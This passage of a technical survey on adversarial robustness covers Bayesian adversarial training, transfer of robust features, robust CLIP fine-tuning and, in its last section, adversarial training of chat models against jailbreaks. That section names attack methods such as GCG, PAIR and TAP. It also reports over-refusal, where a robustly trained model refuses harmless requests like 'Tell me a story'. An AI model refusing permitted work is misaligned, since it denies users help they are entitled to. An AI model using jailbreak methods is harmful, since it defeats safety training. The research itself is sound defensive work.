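Since the posterior alone gives little protection, a natural next step is to train a Bayesian network on attacked images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, had already observed that a plain Bayesian network is no more robust than an ordinary one. They added an attack to the variational objective:

$$\min_q\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{x_i'\in S(x_i)}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x_i',y_i)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

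For each batch, the algorithm runs PGD, draws a set of weights from q and updates the means and standard deviations to lower the loss on the attacked images. It multiplies the KL term by a factor of at most 1 because the full penalty can be too strong for a large network or a small dataset.

Adv-BNN reached 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.035 (about 9/255), compared with 31.1% for PGD training. It lost less than one point of clean accuracy. On STL-10, which has larger images and only 5,000 labelled training examples, Adv-BNN reached 37.6% and PGD training reached 27.4%.

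These attacks used a fresh set of weights at each PGD step. Liu and colleagues expected the randomness to average out over many steps, and found that raising the number of steps to 1,000 hardly changed the results. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) instead averaged the gradient over several sets of weights within each step. This lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy on STL-10 from 37.6% to 30.3% at a budget of 0.035, and from 21.1% to 8.6% at 0.07. An ordinary network with better-tuned PGD training scored 30.6% and 10.8%, so Adv-BNN was no longer more robust. Its clean accuracy, 59.9%, was still six points higher than that network's.

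Training Adv-BNN on the stronger attack raised its accuracy to 31.2% and 13.4% but removed its lead on clean images. Zimmermann considered the gain in robustness too small to be significant. The averaged attack targets the average loss. Feng and colleagues consider this weaker than attacking the averaged prediction, so a stronger attack might lower Adv-BNN's accuracy further. Zimmermann did not retest the CIFAR-10 result because of problems with the published code.

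### Bayesian Adversarial Learning

In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), Ye and Zhu put a distribution over the attacked data as well as over the weights. They argued that training on a single worst case ignores attackers who go beyond the limits assumed in training. Their method alternates between two random draws. It first draws an altered dataset D̃ given the current weights, and then draws new weights given D̃:

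$$p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)\propto\exp\big(L(\tilde D;\theta)-\alpha\,c(\tilde D,D)\big),\qquad p(\theta\mid\tilde D)\propto\exp\big(-L(\tilde D;\theta)\big)\,p(\theta)$$

L is the total loss, c measures how much the data have changed, and α sets the strength of the penalty for changing them. The first draw resembles the Bayesian adversary of Ding and colleagues, but their defender trains a single set of weights. After many rounds, the classifier averages the predictions from all the sets of weights it has collected.

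This procedure has the form of Gibbs sampling, which samples from a joint distribution by repeatedly drawing each unknown given the other. Gibbs sampling needs both draws to come from the same joint distribution. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), one reviewer pointed out that the paper did not analyse that distribution and asked what the sampled weights would represent. Another saw little improvement over the baselines and slightly worse results at small budgets.

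Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, proved that the joint distribution does not exist. If it did, the second draw would require it to have the form

$$p(\theta,\tilde D\mid D)=\exp\big(-L(\tilde D;\theta)\big)\,p(\theta)\,g(\tilde D,D)$$

where g doesn't depend on θ. For fixed weights, the probability of D̃ would then be proportional to exp(−L)g. The first draw requires it to be proportional to exp(L − αc), so g would have to be proportional to exp(2L − αc). That expression depends on θ through the loss, which is a contradiction. The only exception is a loss that splits into one part depending on the weights and another depending on the data. In that case, altering the data would affect every network equally.

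A small example shows the conflict. Suppose weights A have a low loss on dataset 1 and a high loss on dataset 2, the reverse holds for weights B, and everything else is equal. Weights with a low loss are more likely to be drawn, so (A, 1) is more probable than (B, 1), and (B, 2) is more probable than (A, 2). Data with a high loss are more likely to be drawn, so (B, 1) is more probable than (B, 2), and (A, 2) is more probable than (A, 1). Together these imply that (A, 1) is more probable than itself, which is impossible.

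Arce and colleagues prove that the sampled weights do not come from a posterior in the sense of Bayes' rule, so the usual Bayesian interpretation of the averaged predictions doesn't apply. The alternating draws may still settle into a stable pattern, and the resulting networks may be useful, but Arce and colleagues make no claim about how well the method works in practice.

### The adversarial channel

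Arce and colleagues' own framework starts from one joint distribution. An adversarial channel, p(x′ | x, θ), gives the probability that an attacker turns the clean input x into x′. The channel can depend on the weights θ, because the attacker may know the model. A channel could add random noise, run an attack and add noise to the result, choose at random among several attacks, or use a second neural network to generate perturbations.

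To build robustness in during training, they assume that each training label came from an unseen corrupted version of the input. The probability of the label is then an average over the channel:

$$p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)=\int p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\,p(x_i'\mid x_i,\theta)\,dx_i'$$

Bayes' rule gives a "robust posterior" proportional to p(θ) multiplied by this probability for every training example. Putting the same probability into the variational objective gives

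$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The logarithm of an average is hard to optimise with random samples, because replacing the average with a sample mean gives a biased gradient. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This gives a lower bound that is easier to maximise:

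$$\mathcal L(q)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The bound can change what the network learns. In the earlier example, three equally likely perturbations have losses of 0, 1 and 3, so the correct label has probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. The exact version averages these probabilities to get 0.47, a loss of 0.75, while the bound averages the losses to get 1.33. In the exact version, each perturbation affects the weight update in proportion to the probability it gives the correct label, so the most damaging one counts for only 3.5%. In the bound it counts for a third. The exact likelihood can be fairly high even if only some plausible perturbations give the correct label a high probability. Much of the robustness may therefore come from the approximation, although Arce and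 colleagues introduce it only to make the computation practical.

Ordinary adversarial training is a limiting case of the framework:

1. Let the channel always produce the worst perturbation in S(x). The average over x′ then has a single term, and the bound is exact.
2. Replace the posterior with its most probable weights. These minimise the sum of the worst-case losses minus log p(θ).
3. Make the prior flat, so that log p(θ) is constant. What remains is the min-max objective.

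With only its first step, the method resembles Adv-BNN, except that it finds a separate perturbation for each set of weights. Adv-BNN looks for a single perturbation that does the most damage on average over the weights.

The framework also includes a defence for use after ordinary training, which infers the clean input behind a suspicious one. The practical version takes a sample of training images, weights each by how likely the channel is to turn it into the received image, and computes the weighted average of the network's predictions for them. Randomised smoothing is a limiting case of this defence.

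### The MNIST test

Arce and colleagues tested small Bayesian networks on MNIST at an L2 budget of 2. The entropy attack in the table is designed to make the network's predictions uncertain instead of wrong.

| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 89% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 79% |
| One-step attack plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 93% |
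| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 94% |
| Learned adversary | 96% | 81% | 60% | 93% |
| Inferring the clean input | 89% | 83% | 81% | 88% |

The first four trained defences used a mixture of altered images and images that were clean or only had noise added. Adding Gaussian noise to the one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. Using a mixture of attacks raised it further, but the gain is too small to be clear because the noisy version's results varied by about six points between runs.

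The comparison is little evidence about PGD training, because the "standard" baseline trained on one-step attacks. Even under a one-step attack, that baseline had only 44% accuracy, and its clean accuracy was nine points below the undefended network's. Noise is also a known remedy for weak one-step training, as Wong and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 with a random start. On MNIST at the same L2 budget, Maini and colleagues' networks, trained with multi-step attacks in three norms, kept 60% to 68% accuracy under a wider range of attacks, so the mixture's 70% under PGD is not clearly better than multi-step training without a Bayesian model. Every network in Arce and colleagues' tests was Bayesian, so the experiments can't show whether the distribution over weights helped.

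They also claim that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against entirely different kinds of attack. Their results are poor evidence for this. According to the main text, the training mixture includes PGD and PGD+, two of the attacks used in testing. But the supplement describes the mixture as Gaussian noise 40% of the time and otherwise one-step attacks on three losses, with a budget of 1. On that description, the test does show robustness to more steps and a budget twice as large. But a one-step attack is the first step of PGD, and the entropy attack targets one of the three losses, so neither is an entirely different kind of attack.

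The learned adversary is a better test, because the network never trained on a hand-designed attack and still reached 60% under PGD. However, the adversary learned to raise the same loss that PGD raises, and all the test attacks were L2 changes of the same maximum size. The experiment included no other norms, warping, recolouring or shifted images.

Inferring the clean input gave the highest accuracy under PGD, but it took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. The test attacks were also general-purpose, and an adaptive attack that targets the comparison with training images might be more effective.

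Arce and colleagues repeated the tests on three small regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number. On the wine-quality data, PGD raised the typical prediction error of an undefended network from 0.75 to 15.19. The error under attack was 6.46 with standard adversarial training, 1.09 with the mixture and 0.90 with the learned adversary. Results on California house prices were much less favourable. Under PGD, the error was 0.43 with no defence, 0.52 with the mixture and 1.69 with standard adversarial training. The learned adversary reduced it slightly, to 0.41, but raised the error on clean data from 0.20 to 0.33. The benefit of the channel therefore varies even among small tasks.

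### Certificates for Bayesian linear regression

For linear regression, researchers can calculate the worst attack exactly and prove a bound on the loss for new data. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, consider a model that predicts θ·x, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the true values. As with a linear classifier, an L2 attack with a budget of δ can shift the prediction by at most δ‖θ‖₂, and the attacker always pushes it away from the true value y. Apart from a constant, the worst-case loss is

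$$\ell_\delta(\theta,x,y)=\frac{\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\delta\|\theta\|_2\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the prediction is 2, the true value is 3, ‖θ‖₂ is 4 and δ is 0.1, the attack raises the error from 1 to 1.4, which nearly doubles the loss. The robust posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of exp(−ℓ_δ) over all training examples. It equals Arce and colleagues' robust posterior when their channel always produces the worst perturbation. Because it comes from a single formula, it doesn't have the inconsistency of Bayesian Adversarial Learning.

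The guarantees use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss of a whole distribution of models. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of n training examples, the expected loss on new data is at most

$$\text{expected training loss}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\theta))+\log(1/\beta)}{n}+\text{a term for the variability of the loss}$$

Sabanayagam and colleagues derived such bounds for the ordinary and the robust posterior, with and without an attack at test time. One of them allows the test budget δ̂ to differ from the training budget δ. It is therefore a guarantee under a mild threat shift, and includes the extra term

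$$\frac{(\hat\delta^2-\delta^2)\,\sigma_p^2\,d}{\sigma^2-2n(\hat\delta^2-\delta^2)\,\sigma_p^2}$$

where d is the number of input values and σ_p² the variance of the prior. This term grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero. With σ² = 1/9, σ_p² = 0.01 and a training budget of 0.1, that happens at a test budget of about 0.125 for 1,000 training examples and 0.103 for 10,000. More data should not make the model less able to cope with a larger budget, so this limit probably comes from the method of proof.

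The bounds are also loose in other ways. The variability term doesn't shrink as n grows, and it depends on the size of the true θ, which a user wouldn't know. Sabanayagam and colleagues checked four of the bounds on synthetic data and acknowledge that the bounds may appear conservative.

On each of seven real datasets, with a budget of 0.1 in both training and testing, the robust posterior had a lower average loss under attack than the ordinary posterior. The improvements were small, from 0.002 to 0.036 on losses of about 1.0 to 1.3. The ordinary posterior did slightly better on clean data in five of the seven datasets. The exact worst-case loss extends to other linear models, including logistic regression, but the certificates cover only linear regression with Gaussian noise.

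## Carrying robustness to new tasks and datasets

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so developers would like to do it once and reuse the network for other tasks. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained on a source dataset and adapts it to a target dataset, usually with different classes. There are several ways to do this:

- With frozen features, the developer keeps every layer except the last and trains a new last layer on clean target images.
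- Ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights on clean target images.
- Adversarial fine-tuning updates the weights on attacked target images, so it brings back much of the cost of adversarial training.

### Frozen features

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, first looked for the part of a network that makes it robust. They divided PGD-trained CIFAR networks into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on clean images of the same dataset. Robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the last blocks, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the features that the earlier layers compute.

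They then froze those features and trained a new last layer for another dataset. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD. The last column is for a network trained adversarially on the target dataset itself.

| Source and target | Budget | Clean, ordinary source | Clean, robust source | PGD, robust source | PGD, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
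| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66% | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

With an ordinary source network, accuracy under PGD was at most 0.05%. Robust features clearly help, but they give only 39% to 51% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the target. Some robustness is lost even when the images come from the same collection. A network trained adversarially on half the CIFAR-100 classes had 25.16% robust accuracy with a new last layer for those classes and 15.86% with a new last layer for the other half.

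Adding several new layers instead of one can make a network look robust when it isn't. With five extra layers on ordinary ImageNet features, a network kept 6.61% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD. An attack with a different loss reduced its accuracy to zero, so the extra layers had only masked the gradients.

### What robust features guarantee

A short calculation links the robustness of the features to robustness on a new task. Let h(x) be the frozen features of image x, and let r(x) be the furthest that any perturbation in the set can move them:

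$$r(x)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

Suppose the new last layer gives class k the score w_k·h(x) + b_k. An attack can then reduce the lead of the correct class y over class k by at most r(x)‖w_y − w_k‖₂. The prediction is therefore sure to stay correct if, for every wrong class k,

$$\frac{(w_y-w_k)\cdot h(x)+b_y-b_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}>r(x)$$

The left side is the distance from the features to the boundary between the two classes. If the lead is 3 and ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ is 4, that distance is 0.75, so an attack that can move the features by at most 0.5 must fail. The robust error on the new task is at most the share of target images that don't meet this condition. The average loss under attack also exceeds the average clean loss by at most a constant times the average of r(x), as in Dai and colleagues' bound on feature variation.

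Since r(x) doesn't depend on the labels or the last layer, its value for an image is the same in every task that uses that image. The value can change with the image, so an extractor that is stable on photographs of animals may not be stable on satellite images. A stable extractor can also be useless for classification. For example, one that gives every image the same features has r(x) = 0. For a deep network, an attack gives only a lower bound on r(x), so it can't certify that the extractor is stable.

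### Fine-tuning the whole network

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features, so it can destroy the robustness they provided. To limit the change, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, λ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖₂, where h₀ is the original robust extractor and x is a clean target image. They moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 with different values of λ:

| Adaptation | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD, 8/255 |
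|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen features | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With almost no penalty, nearly all the robustness disappeared. At λ = 0.005, the network was about as robust as with frozen features and seven points more accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues describe clean accuracy with the penalty as comparable to that of a network with ordinary features, which were also frozen. Clean accuracy was still about ten points lower than with nearly unrestricted fine-tuning.

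They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, starting from a robust ImageNet network and varying the amount of CIFAR-100 data. With very few images per class, frozen features gave better clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, but frozen features were still more accurate on clean images and took a third of the time. Adversarial fine-tuning also beat adversarial training from scratch, so a robust starting point is useful even for a developer who has enough compute to run attacks on the target dataset.

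### Robust networks and clean accuracy

Salman and colleagues (2020) studied a different benefit, higher accuracy on clean images from the target task. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that fine-tuning works significantly better starting from a robust ImageNet network than from an ordinary one. Fine-tuning could work better even if it removed all the robustness, so this result is not evidence that robustness itself transfers.

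Starting from a robust network does not always improve accuracy on a new dataset. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with frozen ImageNet features, the robust network was 2.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 points less on CIFAR-100. They tested only one robust network, trained with an L∞ budget of 5/255, and a different budget or full fine-tuning might reverse the result.

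### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

Some models can perform a new classification task without training on it. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million images with captions from the web. It has an image encoder and a text encoder that each output a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moved each image's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

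To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification, and the text embeddings replace the last layer used in the earlier experiments. On its own, CLIP has almost no robustness. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its average accuracy across 14 datasets at 62.03% on clean images and 0.05% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 1/255.

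Mao and colleagues (2023) introduced TeCoA, which adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder on one labelled dataset and keeps the text encoder frozen. It uses the image's similarity to each class text as that class's score and runs ordinary PGD training on the cross-entropy. At test time, the user replaces the class texts with those of another dataset.

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), uses no labels or class texts. If h is the image encoder being trained and h₀ the original one, it minimises

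$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

This is close to r(x) in the earlier bound. If the distance is small on a new dataset, any classifier that worked well with CLIP's original embeddings should keep most of its accuracy under attack. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, say that FARE was a response to TeCoA's poor generalisation to other classification tasks and the harm it does to larger vision-language systems that use its encoder.

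FARE can be less robust than TeCoA on new datasets, but it is more accurate on clean images. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with each method on Tiny-ImageNet and tested the resulting models on 15 other datasets. FARE averaged 58.68% on clean images and 17.88% under PGD at 1/255, while TeCoA averaged 43.08% and 26.00%. When they fine-tuned on ImageNet, the gap in robust accuracy almost closed (30.86% for FARE and 31.29% for TeCoA), and FARE was still about five points ahead on clean images.

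Neither method protects the text encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE's idea to text and raised CLIP's accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3% on news articles with one altered character.

### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods change what the attack targets or what data it uses:

- Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, replaces the single class text with five descriptions from a language model, and the attack lowers the average similarity to all five.
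- Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, use an ordinary CLIP model with a different architecture as a teacher. Attacks made for one architecture often fail on another, so the teacher's answers on the attacked images are still useful. They call the method HPT-GPD.
- Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, also attack broader categories, such as "canine" as well as "wolf".
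- Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, drops class labels and trains CLIP to match a million attacked web images with their captions.

All four groups used the same size of CLIP model and trained against L∞ attacks of 1/255 with two or three PGD steps. The table shows their results against test attacks of the same size. The PGD test attack used 100 steps for SAFT, 20 for the hierarchical method and 10 for the other two. The averages leave out the source dataset, except for the 42.72% average, which includes ImageNet. The stronger attack is AutoAttack, except for HPT-GPD, which was tested against AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks.

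| Method | Fine-tuning data | Source, PGD | Others, clean | Others, PGD | Others, stronger attack | TeCoA in same study, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT | Tiny-ImageNet | 53.27% | 55.27% | 35.35% | 30.06% | 26.00% |
| HPT-GPD | Tiny-ImageNet | 19.62% | 57.50% | 36.19% | 12.04% | 27.47% |
| Hierarchical | ImageNet | 47.81% | 62.21% | 44.09% | 42.72% | 38.73% |
| AdvFLYP | Web images and captions | – | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% | 33.77% |

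Each method beats TeCoA by five to nine points under PGD in its own study. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Three of these groups fine-tuned TeCoA on ImageNet at 1/255, tested it on CIFAR-10, and got 33.0%, 37.5% and 60.1%. The number of attack steps can't explain this spread, because the test with the fewest steps should have given the highest accuracy, but it gave 37.5%.

Weak attacks explain some of the other differences. CLIP with no defence kept 42.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Fu and colleagues' PGD test, but 0.77% in Xing and colleagues' test, which used the same architecture, budget and number of steps. The HPT-GPD figure under PGD is therefore probably far too high, and the 12.04% under Auto-PGD is a better estimate.

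SAFT's result also needs an independent check. It builds on the loss of an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, which uses text to guide the encoder's attention. Xing and colleagues measured TGA-ZSR's accuracy at 37.93% under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 28.89% under AutoAttack. The fine-tuning datasets differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a gap. Either TGA-ZSR masks gradients in some settings or one of the evaluations has an error. Zhang and colleagues' results for a larger CLIP model have a more obvious problem, because the reported accuracy under attack equals the clean accuracy to two decimal places on three datasets.

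The averages also combine very different results. SAFT's accuracy under PGD was 78.97% on STL-10, which contains everyday objects and animals, but 12.42% on satellite images and 4.53% on aircraft images. Its clean accuracy on aircraft was only 13.39%, so an attack had little accuracy to remove. On PCAM, which tests whether a model can detect tumours in tissue images, its clean accuracy was 49.86%, no better than guessing. Its 47.09% accuracy under attack there raises the average without showing any useful robustness.

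The fine-tuning data affects how widely robustness extends. Xing and colleagues compared AdvFLYP with PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP. PMG-AFT, which was trained on ImageNet, was eight points more robust on that dataset (39.42% against 31.15%), but AdvFLYP was three points ahead on the 14 other datasets and one point ahead on shifted versions of ImageNet. Xing and colleagues also applied the caption-matching loss to ImageNet images with generated captions. This improved robustness over earlier methods, but by less than training on web images did. Both the loss and the broader data therefore seem to help.

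### Larger budgets

A budget of 1/255 is small compared with the usual 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues also attacked their Tiny-ImageNet models at 4/255, average accuracy on the 15 other datasets fell from 26.00% to 2.31% for TeCoA, from 27.54% to 6.47% for PMG-AFT, from 31.50% to 7.13% for TGA-ZSR and from 35.35% to 8.65% for SAFT. On satellite images and aircraft, PMG-AFT scored less than 0.5% and every other method scored 0.00%.

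These models were trained at 1/255, so the test combines new datasets with an attack four times as large as any in training. Dong and colleagues separated the two effects by also training at 4/255, which raised their method's average accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 9.92% to 19.04%. But it also lowered average clean accuracy from 62.14% to 38.75%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.71%. The method had averaged 44.34% under PGD when trained and tested at 1/255, so training at 4/255 recovered only about a quarter of the robust accuracy lost to the stronger attack.

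### Learning a new task from examples in the prompt

A transformer can also learn a task from labelled examples in its input, without any change to its weights (in-context learning). If adversarial training on many tasks taught it to do this robustly, users could give it clean examples of a new task and get a robust classifier without running any attacks.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that robustness can carry over to new tasks for a family of artificial tasks. Each task has two classes, y = ±1, and inputs x = yUa. The vector a comes from a normal distribution whose mean μ and covariance Σ are the same for every task, while U is a random rotation that differs between tasks. The transformer uses linear attention, a simplified form that theorists can analyse. It sees N clean examples and then must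 classify a new input that an attacker has changed within an L2 budget.

For a known task, the best robust classifier uses the weights

$$U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Suppose there are two features with means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01, and U leaves them unchanged. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 20, because the second feature is small but very reliable. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time on clean inputs, but an attack with a budget of 0.54 reduces its accuracy to about 0.5%. At that budget τ is 1, and the best weights are about 0.5 and 0.2. Clean accuracy falls to 86%, while accuracy under attack rises to 69%.

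The examples in the prompt reveal the rotation, while adversarial pretraining teaches the transformer how much to rely on each kind of feature. With T pretraining tasks, Kumano proved that the trained transformer's robust error on any task in the family exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

with high probability. The proof requires enough layers for the complexity of Σ and μ (two in this example), a budget smaller than the length of μ, and training that finds the lowest loss. Ordinary pretraining can't reach the optimum in cases like this one, even with unlimited tasks and examples. As in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, robust prediction also needs more examples. For the same gap from the best possible error, one example can be enough for clean inputs, while attacked inputs need a number proportional to √d, where d is the number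 of input values.

An earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues covered only one-layer transformers and features of two sizes, and bounded the average margin under attack instead of the error rate. The new theorem is much stronger, but its "unseen" tasks are all rotations of the same problem. It doesn't cover tasks with a different mean or covariance, let alone photographs of new objects.

Kumano therefore also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention to tell apart two classes of real images, using classes at test time that were absent from pretraining:

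| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining, clean | Same, attacked | Adversarial pretraining, clean | Same, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 77.4% | 27.6% | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% | 23.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining roughly doubled accuracy under attack on Tiny-ImageNet and did even better on Caltech-256. But the two classes are equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack. The Tiny-ImageNet result is barely above 50%, which makes Caltech-256 the better evidence that in-context robustness can extend to new classes of real images.

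## Adversarial training of language models against new jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer such a request anyway. It is a kind of adversarial example, because the right response is still to refuse.

### What changes when the input is text

An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep the change within a set limit. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker looking for a jailbreak can write any prompt, so the perturbation set has no agreed boundary. A trainer can still choose a set, such as every prompt that adds 20 tokens to a given request (tokens are the words and word fragments a language model reads). But a real attacker can go outside that set, so a useful defence has to work against unforeseen attacks.

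Searching the set is also harder. Tokens are discrete, so a small step along a gradient doesn't lead from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings. GCG, a widely used algorithm for searching them, takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion weights.

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model carries out the harmful request or clearly tries to, even if the result contains errors. Another language model judges whether it did, and it agreed with human raters on about 93% of answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so lower is better. This rate depends heavily on the test procedure, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

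A model could reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing every request. Greater robustness can therefore come with more needless refusals, or over-refusal, much as it can come with lower clean accuracy in image classification.

### Training on attack prompts

Mazeika and colleagues' training method, R2D2, uses GCG as its attack. Like free adversarial training, it saves computation by carrying attacks over from one update to the next. It keeps a pool of 180 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer that the attack tries to produce. For each update, R2D2

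1. draws eight prompts from the pool,
2. improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and
3. updates the weights to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.

Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. If t is the harmful answer, r the refusal and f the probability the model gives to an answer, the loss is

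$$-\log\big(1-f(t\mid x)\big)-\log f(r\mid x)+L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. The table compares the trained model with Zephyr 7B, which started from the same base model but had no adversarial training. The figures are attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
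| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 generalised well to AutoPrompt, which searches over tokens as GCG does. It helped much less against PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite requests. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

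Requests of a new kind, which came with a passage of text that they referred to, succeeded 48% of the time even without an attack, compared with 1% for HarmBench's standard requests.

Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 lost only a little usefulness, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. But *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politer version, so it had partly learned to respond to the grammar of its training prompts instead of their content.

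Many usefulness tests miss this because they leave out the chat template, the markup that normally surrounds a user's message. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while Zephyr refused none.

### Training on changes to word embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradient attacks work on them. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), lets the attack move each token's embedding by a limited L2 distance. For the models with 7 billion weights, the limit was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding size.

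Each harmful prompt x has a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. CAT takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation δ that makes ŷ more likely, then updates the weights to lower

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, each with a prompt x_u and an answer y_u, and there are seven of these for every harmful prompt. The second term has no lower bound, and in early experiments, models stopped answering harmless requests when it fell too far. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore greatly weaken each of the first two terms once it falls below a set value.

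A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. Its loss compares the model with the original one, f₀:

$$\Big(\log\frac{f(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was in the original model. The loss rises again if the ratio goes higher, which discourages extreme changes.

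Every test attack involves a threat shift, because the attacks all use real words or tokens, while most of the perturbed embeddings used in training don't correspond to any real text. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after training, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
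| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
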